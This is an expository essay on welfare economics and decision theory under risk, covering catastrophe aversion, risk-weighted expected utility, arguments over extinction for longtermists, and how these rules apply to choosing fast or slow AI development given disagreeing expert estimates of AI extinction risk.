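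People may also become less sensitive to differences between large death tolls. A study of road accidents estimated γ at 0.84, which makes an accident with six deaths only about 4.5 times as bad as one with a single death. Dread can have the opposite effect. A study that included nuclear accidents found strong aversion, which Rheinberger and Treich link to how little control people have over such accidents.

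Experiments with real money give less clear results. In one, people were willing to pay more to insure against a loss when their risk was independent of other people's, which suggests they would rather lose together. But players show no consistent preference in games where they choose between matching and opposite results.

None of this evidence is a good guide to people's views on extinction. The choices about lives are hypothetical, mostly concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, and date from 2012 or earlier. People who would rather prevent thirty separate railway accidents than one large one need not think that human extinction is less bad than the same number of deaths spread over several centuries.

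### Testing the rules on twenty bold people

The evaluator can instead choose a rule and examine what it implies. Suppose all twenty people in the running example are bolder, so they all want Advance. Now add a policy called "Scatter", under which exactly four of the twenty, picked at random, end up with 0.25 and the other sixteen end up with 8. Each person has an 80% chance of 8 and a 20% chance of 0.25, just as under Advance, but under Advance all twenty get the same outcome.

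Adding up expected utilities gives Advance and Scatter the same value. So does any rule based only on each person's own gamble, and any rule that applies a concave function to each person's utility and then adds. To value the two policies differently, a rule has to make the value of one person's result depend on how others do in the same state. Such a rule violates individual stochastic dominance, which requires indifference between two policies when each person faces the same gamble under both.

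Fleurbaey's rule works out the equally distributed equivalent in each state and then takes its expected value:

W = E[ φ⁻¹( (1/n) × Σᵢ φ(uᵢ) ) ],

where uᵢ is person i's utility and φ is increasing and concave. The more curved φ is, the more inequality within a state lowers the result.

Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed a multiplicative rule in 2008. In Rheinberger and Treich's notation it is

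W = E[ (1/ε) × (1 − Πᵢ(1 − εuᵢ)) ],

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together, and ε must be small enough to keep each of them positive. For two people, the value in a state comes to u₁ + u₂ − εu₁u₂. If ε is positive, the last term lowers the value when both people do well or both do badly, and raises it when one is above zero and the other below. The rule is therefore averse to catastrophes, and a negative ε makes it accept them.

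Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, begin from a different view of who bears a risk. They treat a future person who might live well or badly as two possible people, each with some probability of existing. Nobody then faces a gamble, so individual attitudes to risk play no part, and only inequality matters. To apply their probability-adjusted rank-discounted rule, the evaluator lines up all the possible lives from worst to best, giving each a length equal to its probability. She then calculates

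W = ∫₀^ν e^(−δρ) × [u(x(ρ)) − u(c)] dρ,

where ν is the expected number of people, x(ρ) is the level at position ρ in the line, c is the critical level and δ is the rate at which weights fall as lives get better.

In the next table, everyone's utility is ln c, the critical level is 1, φ(u) = −e^(−u), ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Hold | Advance | Scatter |
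|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 13.9 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Multiplicative | 10.1 | 2.9 | 15.5 |
| Rank-discounted | 3.40 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

An evaluator using Fleurbaey's rule accepts Advance and rejects Scatter. Everyone is equal in each state of Advance, so she adopts their own view that it is worth a sure 4. Under Scatter she knows that four people will be ruined and sixteen will be rich, and with this φ she judges that to be as bad as 1.11 for everyone. Concern for equality within each state therefore favours common fates, the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Fleurbaey draws the same conclusion from a hazard that gives each of two people an even chance of dying. He ranks it worst if exactly one of them is sure to die, less bad if their risks are independent, and least bad if they live or die together. He admits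 that the last comparison is less intuitive than the others, but attributes this to the illusion behind catastrophe aversion.

The multiplicative rule ranks the three policies in the opposite order. An evaluator who follows it rejects Advance, even though all twenty people want it and everyone would end up equally well off. The same evaluator approves Scatter, where the results are as unequal as they can be.

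Asheim and Zuber's rule ranks Advance and Scatter equally, because both contain an expected sixteen lives at 8 and four at 0.25. It rejects both whenever δ is above about 0.11, because it gives the worst lives the most weight. A society can therefore be more cautious than its members without being averse to catastrophes.

Extinction changes the comparison again. When failure under Advance meant that the twenty would never be born, an evaluator adding up utilities above a critical level of 1 accepted any risk below 67%. If each missing person has a utility of zero, the multiplicative rule lowers this limit to 43%. The rank-discounted rule raises it to 90%. With δ at 0.2, cutting the expected number of people at 8 from twenty to ten reduces total value by only 12%, so the rule gives little weight to losing additional lives that are no better than the rest. An evaluator who adopted it to protect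 people from terrible lives might be surprised by how much extinction risk it allows.

Fleurbaey's rule does not give a fixed answer to this question. Fleurbaey and Zuber extend it to populations of different sizes by multiplying the equally distributed equivalent by one number and adding another, both dependent on population size. Suppose the multiplier is the population size, the added number is zero, and an empty world has a value of zero. The limit is then again 67%, because everyone who exists is equally well off.

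Fleurbaey and Zuber find that their approach can justify paying more than a utilitarian would to prevent a less extreme disaster if it would leave its victims worse off than people today, because the losses would widen the gap between generations. The approach can justify paying less than a utilitarian would if the victims would still be better off than people today, because the losses may then narrow that gap.

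In a simple model that Rheinberger and Treich analyse, a planner pays to reduce the harm each victim suffers. The best amount for a utilitarian planner to spend depends only on the expected number of victims, and a catastrophe-averse planner spends more. But she does not necessarily increase her spending when the same expected losses become more concentrated in one disaster. Whether she does depends on finer details of her attitude to losses.

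### The cost to Bob

A simpler way to make society cautious is to add up well-being in each state and apply a concave function, such as the logarithm, to the total. In the Ann and Bob table, this method ranks f above g, even though f is worse for Bob and no better for Ann. The totals are 2 and 7 under f and 10 and 1 under g, so the expected logarithm is 1.32 for f and 1.15 for g.

Fleurbaey's rule also picks f. The multiplicative rule picks g with the numbers in the table, but it switches to f if ε is 0.05 and Ann lives at 6 instead of 1, because her higher level makes Bob's gain in the same state count for less. Asheim and Zuber's rule always picks g, since the two prospects contain the same possible lives at level 1 and the only other possible life is better in g.

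Defenders of ex post rules reply that people's preferences before the risk resolves ignore unfair results. Fleurbaey gives an example in which a coin toss leaves either Ann with 4 and Bob with 0, or Bob with 4 and Ann with 0. Each is indifferent between the toss and a sure 2. The evaluator knows that one will end up with 4 and the other with 0, but not who will get which. If Ann and Bob knew how the coin would land, the loser would want the sure 2. Fleurbaey argues that the evaluator should give what the loser would want with full information priority over what both want without it.

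This is a good reply when the evaluator knows the final distribution, as she does under Scatter. It can't justify refusing Advance, because the twenty will be equal whatever happens and she knows no more than they do about which state will occur. Fleurbaey himself criticises rules that override unanimous preferences when no inequality can result. The reply also doesn't help much with Bob, since preventing the inequality under g would do nothing for Ann.

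Fleurbaey's rule has a related problem even when the choice doesn't affect anyone's existence. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a sure 2, and Ann could exchange hers for an even chance of 4.2 or 0.2. Her expected level would rise to 2.2, and Bob would still have 2. If Ann were alone, she could take the gamble under the rule. But with Bob included and φ(u) = √u, the gamble lowers the value the rule assigns from 2 to 1.93, so she should refuse under the rule, even if Bob died long ago.

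Fleurbaey proves that an evaluator who respects dominance and lets any group take an equal risk that affects nobody else must rank prospects by a weighted sum of utilities, with no aversion to inequality. He calls this result a serious challenge to his own approach. One response is to leave the dead out of the calculation, but then a plan's ranking can change just because time has passed. He also argues that living people have some reason to avoid risks that could leave them worse off than their ancestors, and compares this to sustainability. That is a reason to care about how far people might fall, but it is less clear why their ancestors' standard of living should set the limit.

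## Choosing for future people whose attitudes to risk are unknown

No survey can reach people who don't exist yet, and they may be most of the people a catastrophe affects. An evaluator could assume that their attitudes to risk will resemble those of people today, use her own attitude, or choose cautiously on their behalf. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues for choosing cautiously, relying on a rival to expected utility theory.

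### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Under expected utility theory, an outcome's weight is its probability, so caution can come only from the curve of the utility function. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility adds a second source of caution, a risk function r that transforms probabilities. List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its value is then

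REU = u₁ + Σₖ₌₂ⁿ r(pₖ + … + pₙ) × (uₖ − uₖ₋₁).

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that. It then adds the gain in utility from each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's utility. Buchak calls people risk avoidant if their risk function is convex, as this one is.

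Suppose humanity's survival has a value of +10 if it goes well, with probability 0.7, and −10 if it goes badly, with probability 0.3. Extinction has a value of 0, as under the critical-level rules. The expected utility of survival is 7 − 3 = 4. With r(p) = p², its value is

−10 + 0.7² × 20 = −0.2,

so certain extinction ranks slightly higher. The chance of a good future would have to exceed 70.7% for survival to come out ahead.

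An evaluator with a sufficiently curved utility function could also prefer extinction here, but she would accept the same gamble if the stakes were too small for curvature to matter. An evaluator with r(p) = p² refuses it however small the stakes are. At +0.01 and −0.01, for example, she values the gamble at −0.0002.

One person can be cautious in both ways. In the running example, someone with logarithmic utility finds Advance as good as a sure 4. If she also has r(p) = p², her certainty equivalent falls to 2.3. Adding the same r for someone with utility −1/c lowers the certainty equivalent from 1.11 to 0.66.

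*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) illustrates the theory with a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The puzzle involves a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in millions of dollars.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. Expected utility theory doesn't allow both preferences, whatever the utility function over money. A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D, so only the last eleven tickets can matter. On those tickets, A matches C and B matches D. Risk-weighted expected utility allows both preferences. If utility is the square root of the prize and r(p) = p², B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.99, while C is worth 0.022 and D is worth 0.012.

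One can defend expected utility theory by including feelings such as regret in the description of the outcomes, as the decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that the theory can't capture the preferences of people who follow her rule, and that such people are rational. She was answering Rachael Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, who had both argued that only expected utility maximisers are rational. Pettigrew now agrees with her that many attitudes to risk are rational.

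### The default to caution

Buchak begins her case for playing safe with the example of an injured acquaintance, which Mogensen (2022) retells in the working-paper version of his article. The injury is either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. If you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

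She generalises this into what she calls the Risk Principle: when choosing for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. Nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk, so she concludes that decisions whose largest effects fall on them should be very risk avoidant, and she applies this to climate policy.

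Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of a gamble's outcomes as about the better half is reasonable, but close to the limit. That makes r(0.5) = 1/6. If r is a power of p, the exponent is about 2.6, and someone with logarithmic utility then finds Advance as good as a sure 1.75. An evaluator who used that function for twenty unborn people would therefore choose Hold, even if their utility functions were as bold as those of the seven. This default fixes only the risk function, so she would still have to guess how curved the utility functions of the unborn will be.

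Buchak treats attitudes to risk differently from other tastes. If most people like chocolate ice cream, she says, that is a reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance, even though a sizeable minority would prefer vanilla. But a majority's willingness to take a risk doesn't justify imposing it on an acquaintance when a sizeable minority would refuse it. She thinks we should take only risks that nobody could reasonably reject.

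Pettigrew (2022), in a working paper on longtermism, accepts this for a sizeable minority but points out that the Risk Principle applies even if there is only a one in a million chance that your acquaintance would refuse the risk. You still wouldn't know their attitude, so you would have to act as though they were extremely cautious. He also doubts that caution should prevail when nothing bad can happen. If a trip to Budapest is sure to be very good and one to Bucharest will be either good or wonderful, it isn't wrong to take a cautious friend to Bucharest.

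Pettigrew proposes giving extra weight to cautious attitudes instead of deferring to the most cautious one. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. Five would go on and three would turn back, and the leader has no time to consult them. He thinks the leader should turn back, because the three more cautious climbers' attitudes count for more when a choice could badly injure everyone. But he doesn't think a cautious minority should always decide. A government, for example, may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people find the danger unacceptable.

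### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Longtermists think the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and improve the lives in it. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (*The Monist*, 2024), Pettigrew argues that if longtermists value outcomes as they usually do but are averse to risk, they should hasten extinction. He presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice.

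His model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of one person's life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

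A donor can do nothing, give to a "Happy Future Fund" that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or give to a "Quiet End Foundation" that raises it by the same amount. (His text gives the change as one in ten thousand, but his formulas use 1 in 100,000.) The other three futures become more or less likely in proportion.

Giving to the Happy Future Fund has an expected value of about a billion years of happy life, which ranks it above giving to the Quiet End Foundation. The ranking reverses for a donor with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, who would find an even chance of 100 units or nothing about as good as a sure 35. For this donor, on Pettigrew's figures, giving to the Fund lowers risk-weighted value by about 9 million units, and giving to the Foundation raises it by the same amount.

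The reversal happens mainly because the risk function greatly reduces the weight of the long happy future, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. It raises the weight of the long miserable future by only half, from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. As a result, the happy future gets about a fifth of the miserable future's weight, even though it is a hundred times as likely.

The result therefore depends on how likely the long futures are. Suppose both become more probable but the happy one stays a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. With r(p) = p^1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes better again once the happy future's probability passes roughly 1 in 10,000. Many longtermists would put that probability far higher.

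Pettigrew also varies other parts of the model. For exponents of 1.5 or more, his conclusion holds whatever the initial probability of extinction and for a wide range of donation effects. It weakens if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future better without making the miserable one worse. By his estimate, the donor should switch to the Happy Future Fund if these achievements multiply the happy future's value by more than 2.5 with an exponent of 1.5, or by about 8 with an exponent of 1.6. The conclusion also weakens if both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future there is. With an exponent of 1.5, even a modest effort to do this makes the Happy Future Fund the better choice, but with an exponent of 2 the effort would have to make the miserable future almost ten times less likely.

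The discussion so far concerns donors who are themselves risk averse, but Pettigrew's stronger argument is meant to apply to all donors. He argues that a donor who chooses on behalf of others should combine those people's risk functions, giving extra weight to the cautious. Since most people are cautious, even a risk-neutral donor might have to give to the Quiet End Foundation.

He suggests that a weighted average might serve as the combined function, but with his own numbers this makes the stronger conclusion hard to reach. Averaging people's risk functions gives the same result as averaging the values those functions assign to each option. The Happy Future Fund gains a billion units for a risk-neutral person and loses 9 million for someone with r(p) = p^1.5. The average therefore favours the Fund unless the cautious have more than a hundred times as much total weight as the risk neutral.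 Even if the cautious are at Buchak's limit of reasonableness, they need about forty times as much. The extra weight given to the three climbers who want to turn back is much smaller than this.

### Whose gamble it is

In reply, Mogensen accepts risk-weighted expected utility and asks what respecting other people's attitudes to risk would require. The Risk Principle covers choices for one person. For a group, an evaluator can add up well-being in each state and then apply the risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does, or work out each person's own risk-weighted value and add those. For a fixed population, the two methods give the same result when r(p) = p but can give different results with any other risk function, as in this example from Mogensen's working paper, where Afryea and Beom-seok both have r(p) = p².

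| | Heads: Afryea | Heads: Beom-seok | Tails: Afryea | Tails: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin flip | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The total is 11 however the coin lands, compared with 10 under the status quo, so an evaluator who looks at totals must flip the coin. But each person values the flip at only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would much rather keep their 5.

Someone might blame this on adding up well-being, so Mogensen adapts Allais's lottery to make the same point without it.

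| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: Afryea | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| E: Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F: Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F: Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

E gives Afryea Allais's gamble A and Beom-seok gamble D, while F gives Afryea B and Beom-seok C. If both have the usual preferences, both prefer F. Yet whichever ticket is drawn, E and F award the same two prizes and differ only in who gets which. Anyone who cares only about how good outcomes are, and doesn't mind who gets what, must therefore be indifferent between them. So choosing F because the people affected prefer it means caring about something besides outcomes. Mogensen thinks respect for their attitudes clearly favours F. If we defer to people's caution because a choice must be justifiable to each of them, it would be strange to choose E against the wishes of both.

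Pettigrew anticipates this kind of complaint. He describes a case where Ann and Bob both prefer one option although the other has a higher total in both states, and replies that every plausible theory that values totals will rank the other option higher despite their preferences. He attributes this conflict to Ann and Bob's different attitudes to risk. That explanation can't apply to Afryea and Beom-seok, whose attitudes are identical.

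Pettigrew's later reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), is better. Suppose Asa and Bea have the same evidence, and Asa reasonably thinks a stock index has a 50% chance of rising while Bea reasonably thinks it has a 25% chance. Utilitarianism doesn't settle which probability to use when choosing for them, because it is a theory about ends. A utilitarian could use a probability that she can justify to both and still value only welfare. Pettigrew says the same of risk functions. The evaluator owes people a justification for the risk function she uses, not for the act she chooses. If they protest that they all preferred the other option, she can answer that each of them was considering their own welfare, while she was considering the total.

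Mogensen responds that a duty to favour some reasonable risk functions over others must still rest on something other than the pursuit of good outcomes. He also finds the proposed answer to Afryea and Beom-seok unconvincing. The evaluator could tell them that E maximises risk-weighted total welfare under their shared risk function, but F does too, and both would under any other risk function. She therefore shows no particular regard for their attitudes by giving this answer.

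Pettigrew's position is coherent, but it gives up most of what made the default to caution attractive, which was Buchak's idea that we should not subject a person to a gamble she might refuse for herself. An evaluator who applies that person's risk function to a different gamble, over everybody's total welfare, may take risks that the person would refuse.

### Testing rules for people who may never exist

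An evaluator who agrees with Mogensen so far will want to add up each person's own risk-weighted value. This is difficult for future people because the formula requires a number for every state, and states in which a person doesn't exist are marked Ω instead. Mogensen considers several ways to solve this problem.

| Rule | If everyone is certain to exist | If some people may not exist |
|---|---|---|
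| Apply the risk function to total well-being | Can go against everybody's preference | Gives a value to every gamble |
| Add up everyone's own risk-weighted value | Respects shared preferences | Gives no value, because some entries are missing |
| Add up only the values of people certain to exist | Respects shared preferences | Ignores nearly everyone in the far future |
| Treat absence as a well-being of zero, then add everyone up | Respects shared preferences | Assigns well-being to people who never exist |
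| Add up people's values within each possible population, then apply the risk function across populations | Respects shared preferences | Can rank a gamble lower because someone gains a good life |

Counting only people who are certain to exist is defensible if morality is partly about justifying our choices to individuals and otherwise impersonal. Mogensen finds this reasonable. But hardly anyone in the distant future is certain to exist whatever we do now, so their attitudes to risk would not count in the decision.

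Mogensen finds the claim that people who never exist have a well-being of zero no more credible than the claim that logic has a temperature, though some philosophers accept it. The rule also has odd results for those who do. Suppose exactly twenty people will exist, each with a well-being of 8. If everyone knows which twenty, the total is 160. If the twenty will be picked at random from 1,000 possible people, each has a 2% chance of existing, and with r(p) = p² each contributes 0.02² × 8 = 0.0032. The total drops to 3.2, although there will be twenty people at 8 either way. Since tiny accidents determine which people are born, the rule would make almost any good future look nearly worthless.

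The last rule in the table is more promising. For each population that might exist, the evaluator calculates the risk-weighted value of each member's life, given that this population exists, and adds up those values. She then applies the risk function to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen tests this rule with an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, in which three states are equally probable and everyone has r(p) = p².

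| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| G: Beom-seok | Ω | 0 | 10 |
| G: Csaba | 0 | 0 | Ω |
| H: Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| H: Beom-seok | Ω | 0 | 10 |
| H: Csaba | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in that Csaba also exists in state 3, with a life worth living. Yet the rule gives G a value of 6.67 and H a value of 4.56.

Under G, each state has a different population, so the evaluator uses the totals 4, 10 and 10 and gets 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so she has to treat them as one event. Given that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1, worth 0.25. The population's total is 5.25, and the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. She has applied the risk function twice, once within the event and once across events. Unlike expected utility,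 risk-weighted expected utility depends on how the states are grouped.

Applying the risk function to totals ranks G and H correctly, at 6.67 and 6.78, but it also overrides Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes to risk when both are certain to exist. Mogensen says he knows of no way to combine people's interests that respects their attitudes to risk in fixed populations and gives acceptable results when the population varies, though he doesn't prove that none exists.

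His reply also doesn't affect Pettigrew's weaker argument. A risk-averse donor who uses her own risk function isn't claiming to respect anybody else's, so how others' attitudes combine doesn't matter to her. She can resist that argument only by rejecting either risk-weighted expected utility for moral choices or the values and probabilities in the model.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute that an evaluator needs to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. They add that a version of the non-identity problem undermines the case for doing so with future people. The non-identity problem arises when a choice that leads to worse lives also determines who will live them. If those lives are still worth living, it is hard to say whom the choice has wronged. The same difficulty arises for a risky policy if the people exposed to its risks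 would never have been born without it.

### Bad outcomes and wasted efforts

A donor can also be averse to the chance that her own money achieves nothing, which has little to do with the people she affects. Suppose 50 people will die unless she buys medicine for them, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that will kill 1,000 others unless she builds a shelter. She can afford only one. The shelter saves 100 lives on average and the medicine saves 50.

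With r(p) = p² applied to total deaths, the shelter is worth −50, since 50 people die whatever happens. The medicine is worth −1,000 + 0.81 × 1,000 = −190. Risk aversion about total deaths therefore strengthens the case for the shelter. If she instead applies the same function to the number of lives she saves, the shelter is worth only 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 50 for the medicine.

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, models these attitudes separately for projects in existential risk reduction, global health, and animal welfare. It uses Buchak's formula for aversion to the worst states of the world. For aversion to making no difference or doing harm, it applies a similar formula to the change a donation causes, and also tries a rule that weights bad results by their size. It treats ambiguity aversion, which is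 discomfort with unknown probabilities, as a further attitude. The table gives the results for two made-up projects against existential risk, one of which is more likely to fail or backfire but has a higher expected value.

| What the donor dislikes | Riskier project | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond lower expected value | Very good if its effects last 10,000 years or more | Very good if its effects last 10,000 years or more |
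| The worst states of the world | Still very good on the same condition | Still very good on the same condition |
| Failing to prevent a catastrophe, or causing one | Worse than doing nothing, even at low levels of aversion | Worse than doing nothing at moderate levels |
| Unknown probabilities | Worse than doing nothing at high levels of aversion | Can remain good |

Where the projects do very well, they are five to a hundred times as cost-effective as the next best option. If their effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, they are about as cost-effective as campaigns to free hens from cages.

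A little aversion to failure is enough to rule these projects out. Suppose a donor will give up saving ten people for certain only if the alternative has at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. If a power function represents her attitude to risk, its exponent is about 1.3, which makes her less cautious than the donor in Pettigrew's model. Rethink Priorities finds that she should support none of the existential-risk projects if she applies that attitude to the difference she makes.

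The cage-free campaigns do well under almost every attitude to risk, because hens can very likely suffer, billions of them live in cages, and there is evidence that the campaigns work. Their estimated cost-effectiveness is more than ten times that of the Against Malaria Foundation, a global health charity. That figure relies on Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much a hen can suffer compared with a human.

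The estimated value of a hypothetical project to improve the water on shrimp farms depends much more on the donor's attitude to risk. Shrimp may feel nothing, in which case the money does no good, but if they suffer, they do so on an enormous scale. A donor averse to the worst states therefore rates the shrimp project about ten times as highly as the malaria charity, while aversion to making no difference narrows the gap.

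Rethink Priorities and Pettigrew both use Buchak's formula, but risk aversion supports preventing extinction in Rethink Priorities' model and hastening it in Pettigrew's. Rethink Priorities includes an existential catastrophe that destroys the value of the future among the bad states, whereas Pettigrew's worst outcome is a billion years of misery, which extinction would prevent. A risk-averse evaluator therefore has to decide how likely such a miserable future is, and how far below zero to value it, before she can tell whether her risk aversion supports preventing extinction or hastening it.

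## Testing the shared-state assumption on futures shaped by AI

Each of these models uses one set of probabilities. To apply the Pareto and dominance principles, an evaluator needs the people concerned to agree on those probabilities and to exist in the same states. These two conditions make up the shared-state assumption. Social aversion to risk aversion also requires that everyone in a state have the same consumption and that the policy not change people's attitudes to risk.

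A choice between fast and slow AI development gives reason to doubt that any of the four conditions holds. Hold now stands for slow development and Advance for fast development, with the same consumption levels as before.

### Disagreement about probabilities

Fleurbaey and Zuber assume that everyone accepts one objective probability measure, but AI researchers have no such shared measure for extinction. In a 2023 survey, they estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The research group AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, whose results came out in September 2026. The median was 10% and the mean 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,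 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania. Only about a tenth of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied.

Other estimates lie further apart. An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

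Some of this spread comes from who answers and how the question is worded. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5%, but they had chosen to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median forecast for when AI could do human work moved by more than 69 years when the question described that milestone differently. Asking language models doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the survey question to 241 models, but their training data probably includes the earlier estimates.

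The gap between 5% and 10% is enough to change a decision. A living cautious person who thinks an early death is as bad as a whole life at 0.25 accepts Advance only if the risk is below 9.7%. She would choose fast development based on the 2023 median of 5% and slow development based on the 2024 median of 10%.

That assumes slow development is safe, which few experts believe. In mid-2026 a panel of experts forecast the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median forecast was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If the cautious person treats these as her own chances of dying early, her expected utility is −0.57 under Hold and −0.51 under Advance, so she switches back to Advance. Her true chances would be lower,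 because most people could survive such a catastrophe. The forecasts also don't estimate what a policy would achieve, and a government that slows down one company hasn't slowed AI progress everywhere.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People who disagree about probabilities can still agree about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Such agreement can be sound, because it can survive a change in beliefs. A bolder person who puts the probability of ruin at 50% and a cautious person who puts it at 10% both prefer Hold, and they would still agree if both put it at 50%.

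In other cases, no shared probability could support the agreement, and the unanimity is spurious in Mongin's sense. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates this with a proposal to require a two-thirds majority to pass an amendment. The amendment's supporters think more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, and its opponents think more than two-thirds are on theirs. Each group expects to win under the two-thirds rule, so both back it.

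An AI race can have the same structure. In this example, the twenty people live in two countries of ten, with four bolder people in country A and three in country B. If the countries race, one becomes rich and the other is ruined.

| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: everyone | 2 | 2 |
| Race: people in A | 8 | 0.25 |
| Race: people in B | 0.25 | 8 |

If people in each country give their own side a 95% chance of winning, all twenty prefer the race, so the race is socially better by ex ante Pareto. But even the bolder people need more than a 60% chance of winning to prefer it, and the two countries can't both have a chance that high. On the fair utilitarian scale with a critical level of 1, the race is worth about −11 whoever wins, while Hold is worth 11.35. An evaluator who defers to the unanimous preference therefore chooses the worse outcome in both states and violates statewise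 dominance.

Economists have looked for ways to weaken the Pareto principle so that it respects only genuine agreement. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility theorem and concludes that, even if society takes a more flexible attitude to beliefs, it is difficult to satisfy Pareto without ignoring some individuals.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) considers people who are unsure of their own tastes. Suppose the seven no longer know whether their utility function is ln c or −1/c. At a 20% risk of ruin, Advance has the higher expected utility under one function and Hold has the higher under the other, so the seven reserve judgment. The thirteen still prefer Hold. Ordinary Pareto doesn't rank the two options, but nobody thinks Advance is at least as good as Hold. Under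 Kurata and Nakamura's principle, Pareto*, society shouldn't think so either. They prove that society must then keep a set of utility functions that includes a weighted sum for every combination of the functions people consider plausible. They also study a weaker requirement, Non-Reversal, under which society must not rank an option at least as high as one that everyone prefers to it.

Pareto* works less well when people are unsure of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that it then leads to another severe impossibility, even if everyone considers the same range of probabilities. In the race, for example, suppose all twenty agree that A's chance of winning lies somewhere between 5% and 95%. Nobody can then say that Hold is at least as good as the race, because people in A would rather race if the chance were 95%, and people in B would rather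 race if it were 5%. Under Pareto*, society therefore can't rank Hold at least as high as the race, although the race has the lower total in both states. The paper weakens Pareto* so that it ignores spurious agreement, which leads to rules under which society keeps every combination of plausible probabilities.

### People who exist under only one policy

People alive today will have existed whatever happens next, so they mostly pass the check on who exists, but later generations almost never do. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that policies affecting mortality or fertility change who will live as well as how well they live. The speed of AI development would affect which children are born by changing where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, since conceiving at a different time results in a different child.

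The table for such children looks like this:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: child born only under slow development | 2 | 2 |
| Hold: child born only under fast development | Ω | Ω |
| Advance: child born only under slow development | Ω | Ω |
| Advance: child born only under fast development | 8 | Ω |

If there is just one child like this, neither Fleurbaey and Zuber's same-states Pareto principle nor Gustafsson and colleagues' correlated axiom applies to the comparison, even if everyone alive agrees.

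Neither principle can say that fast development is better or worse for the unborn, or for humanity as a whole.

### Winners and losers

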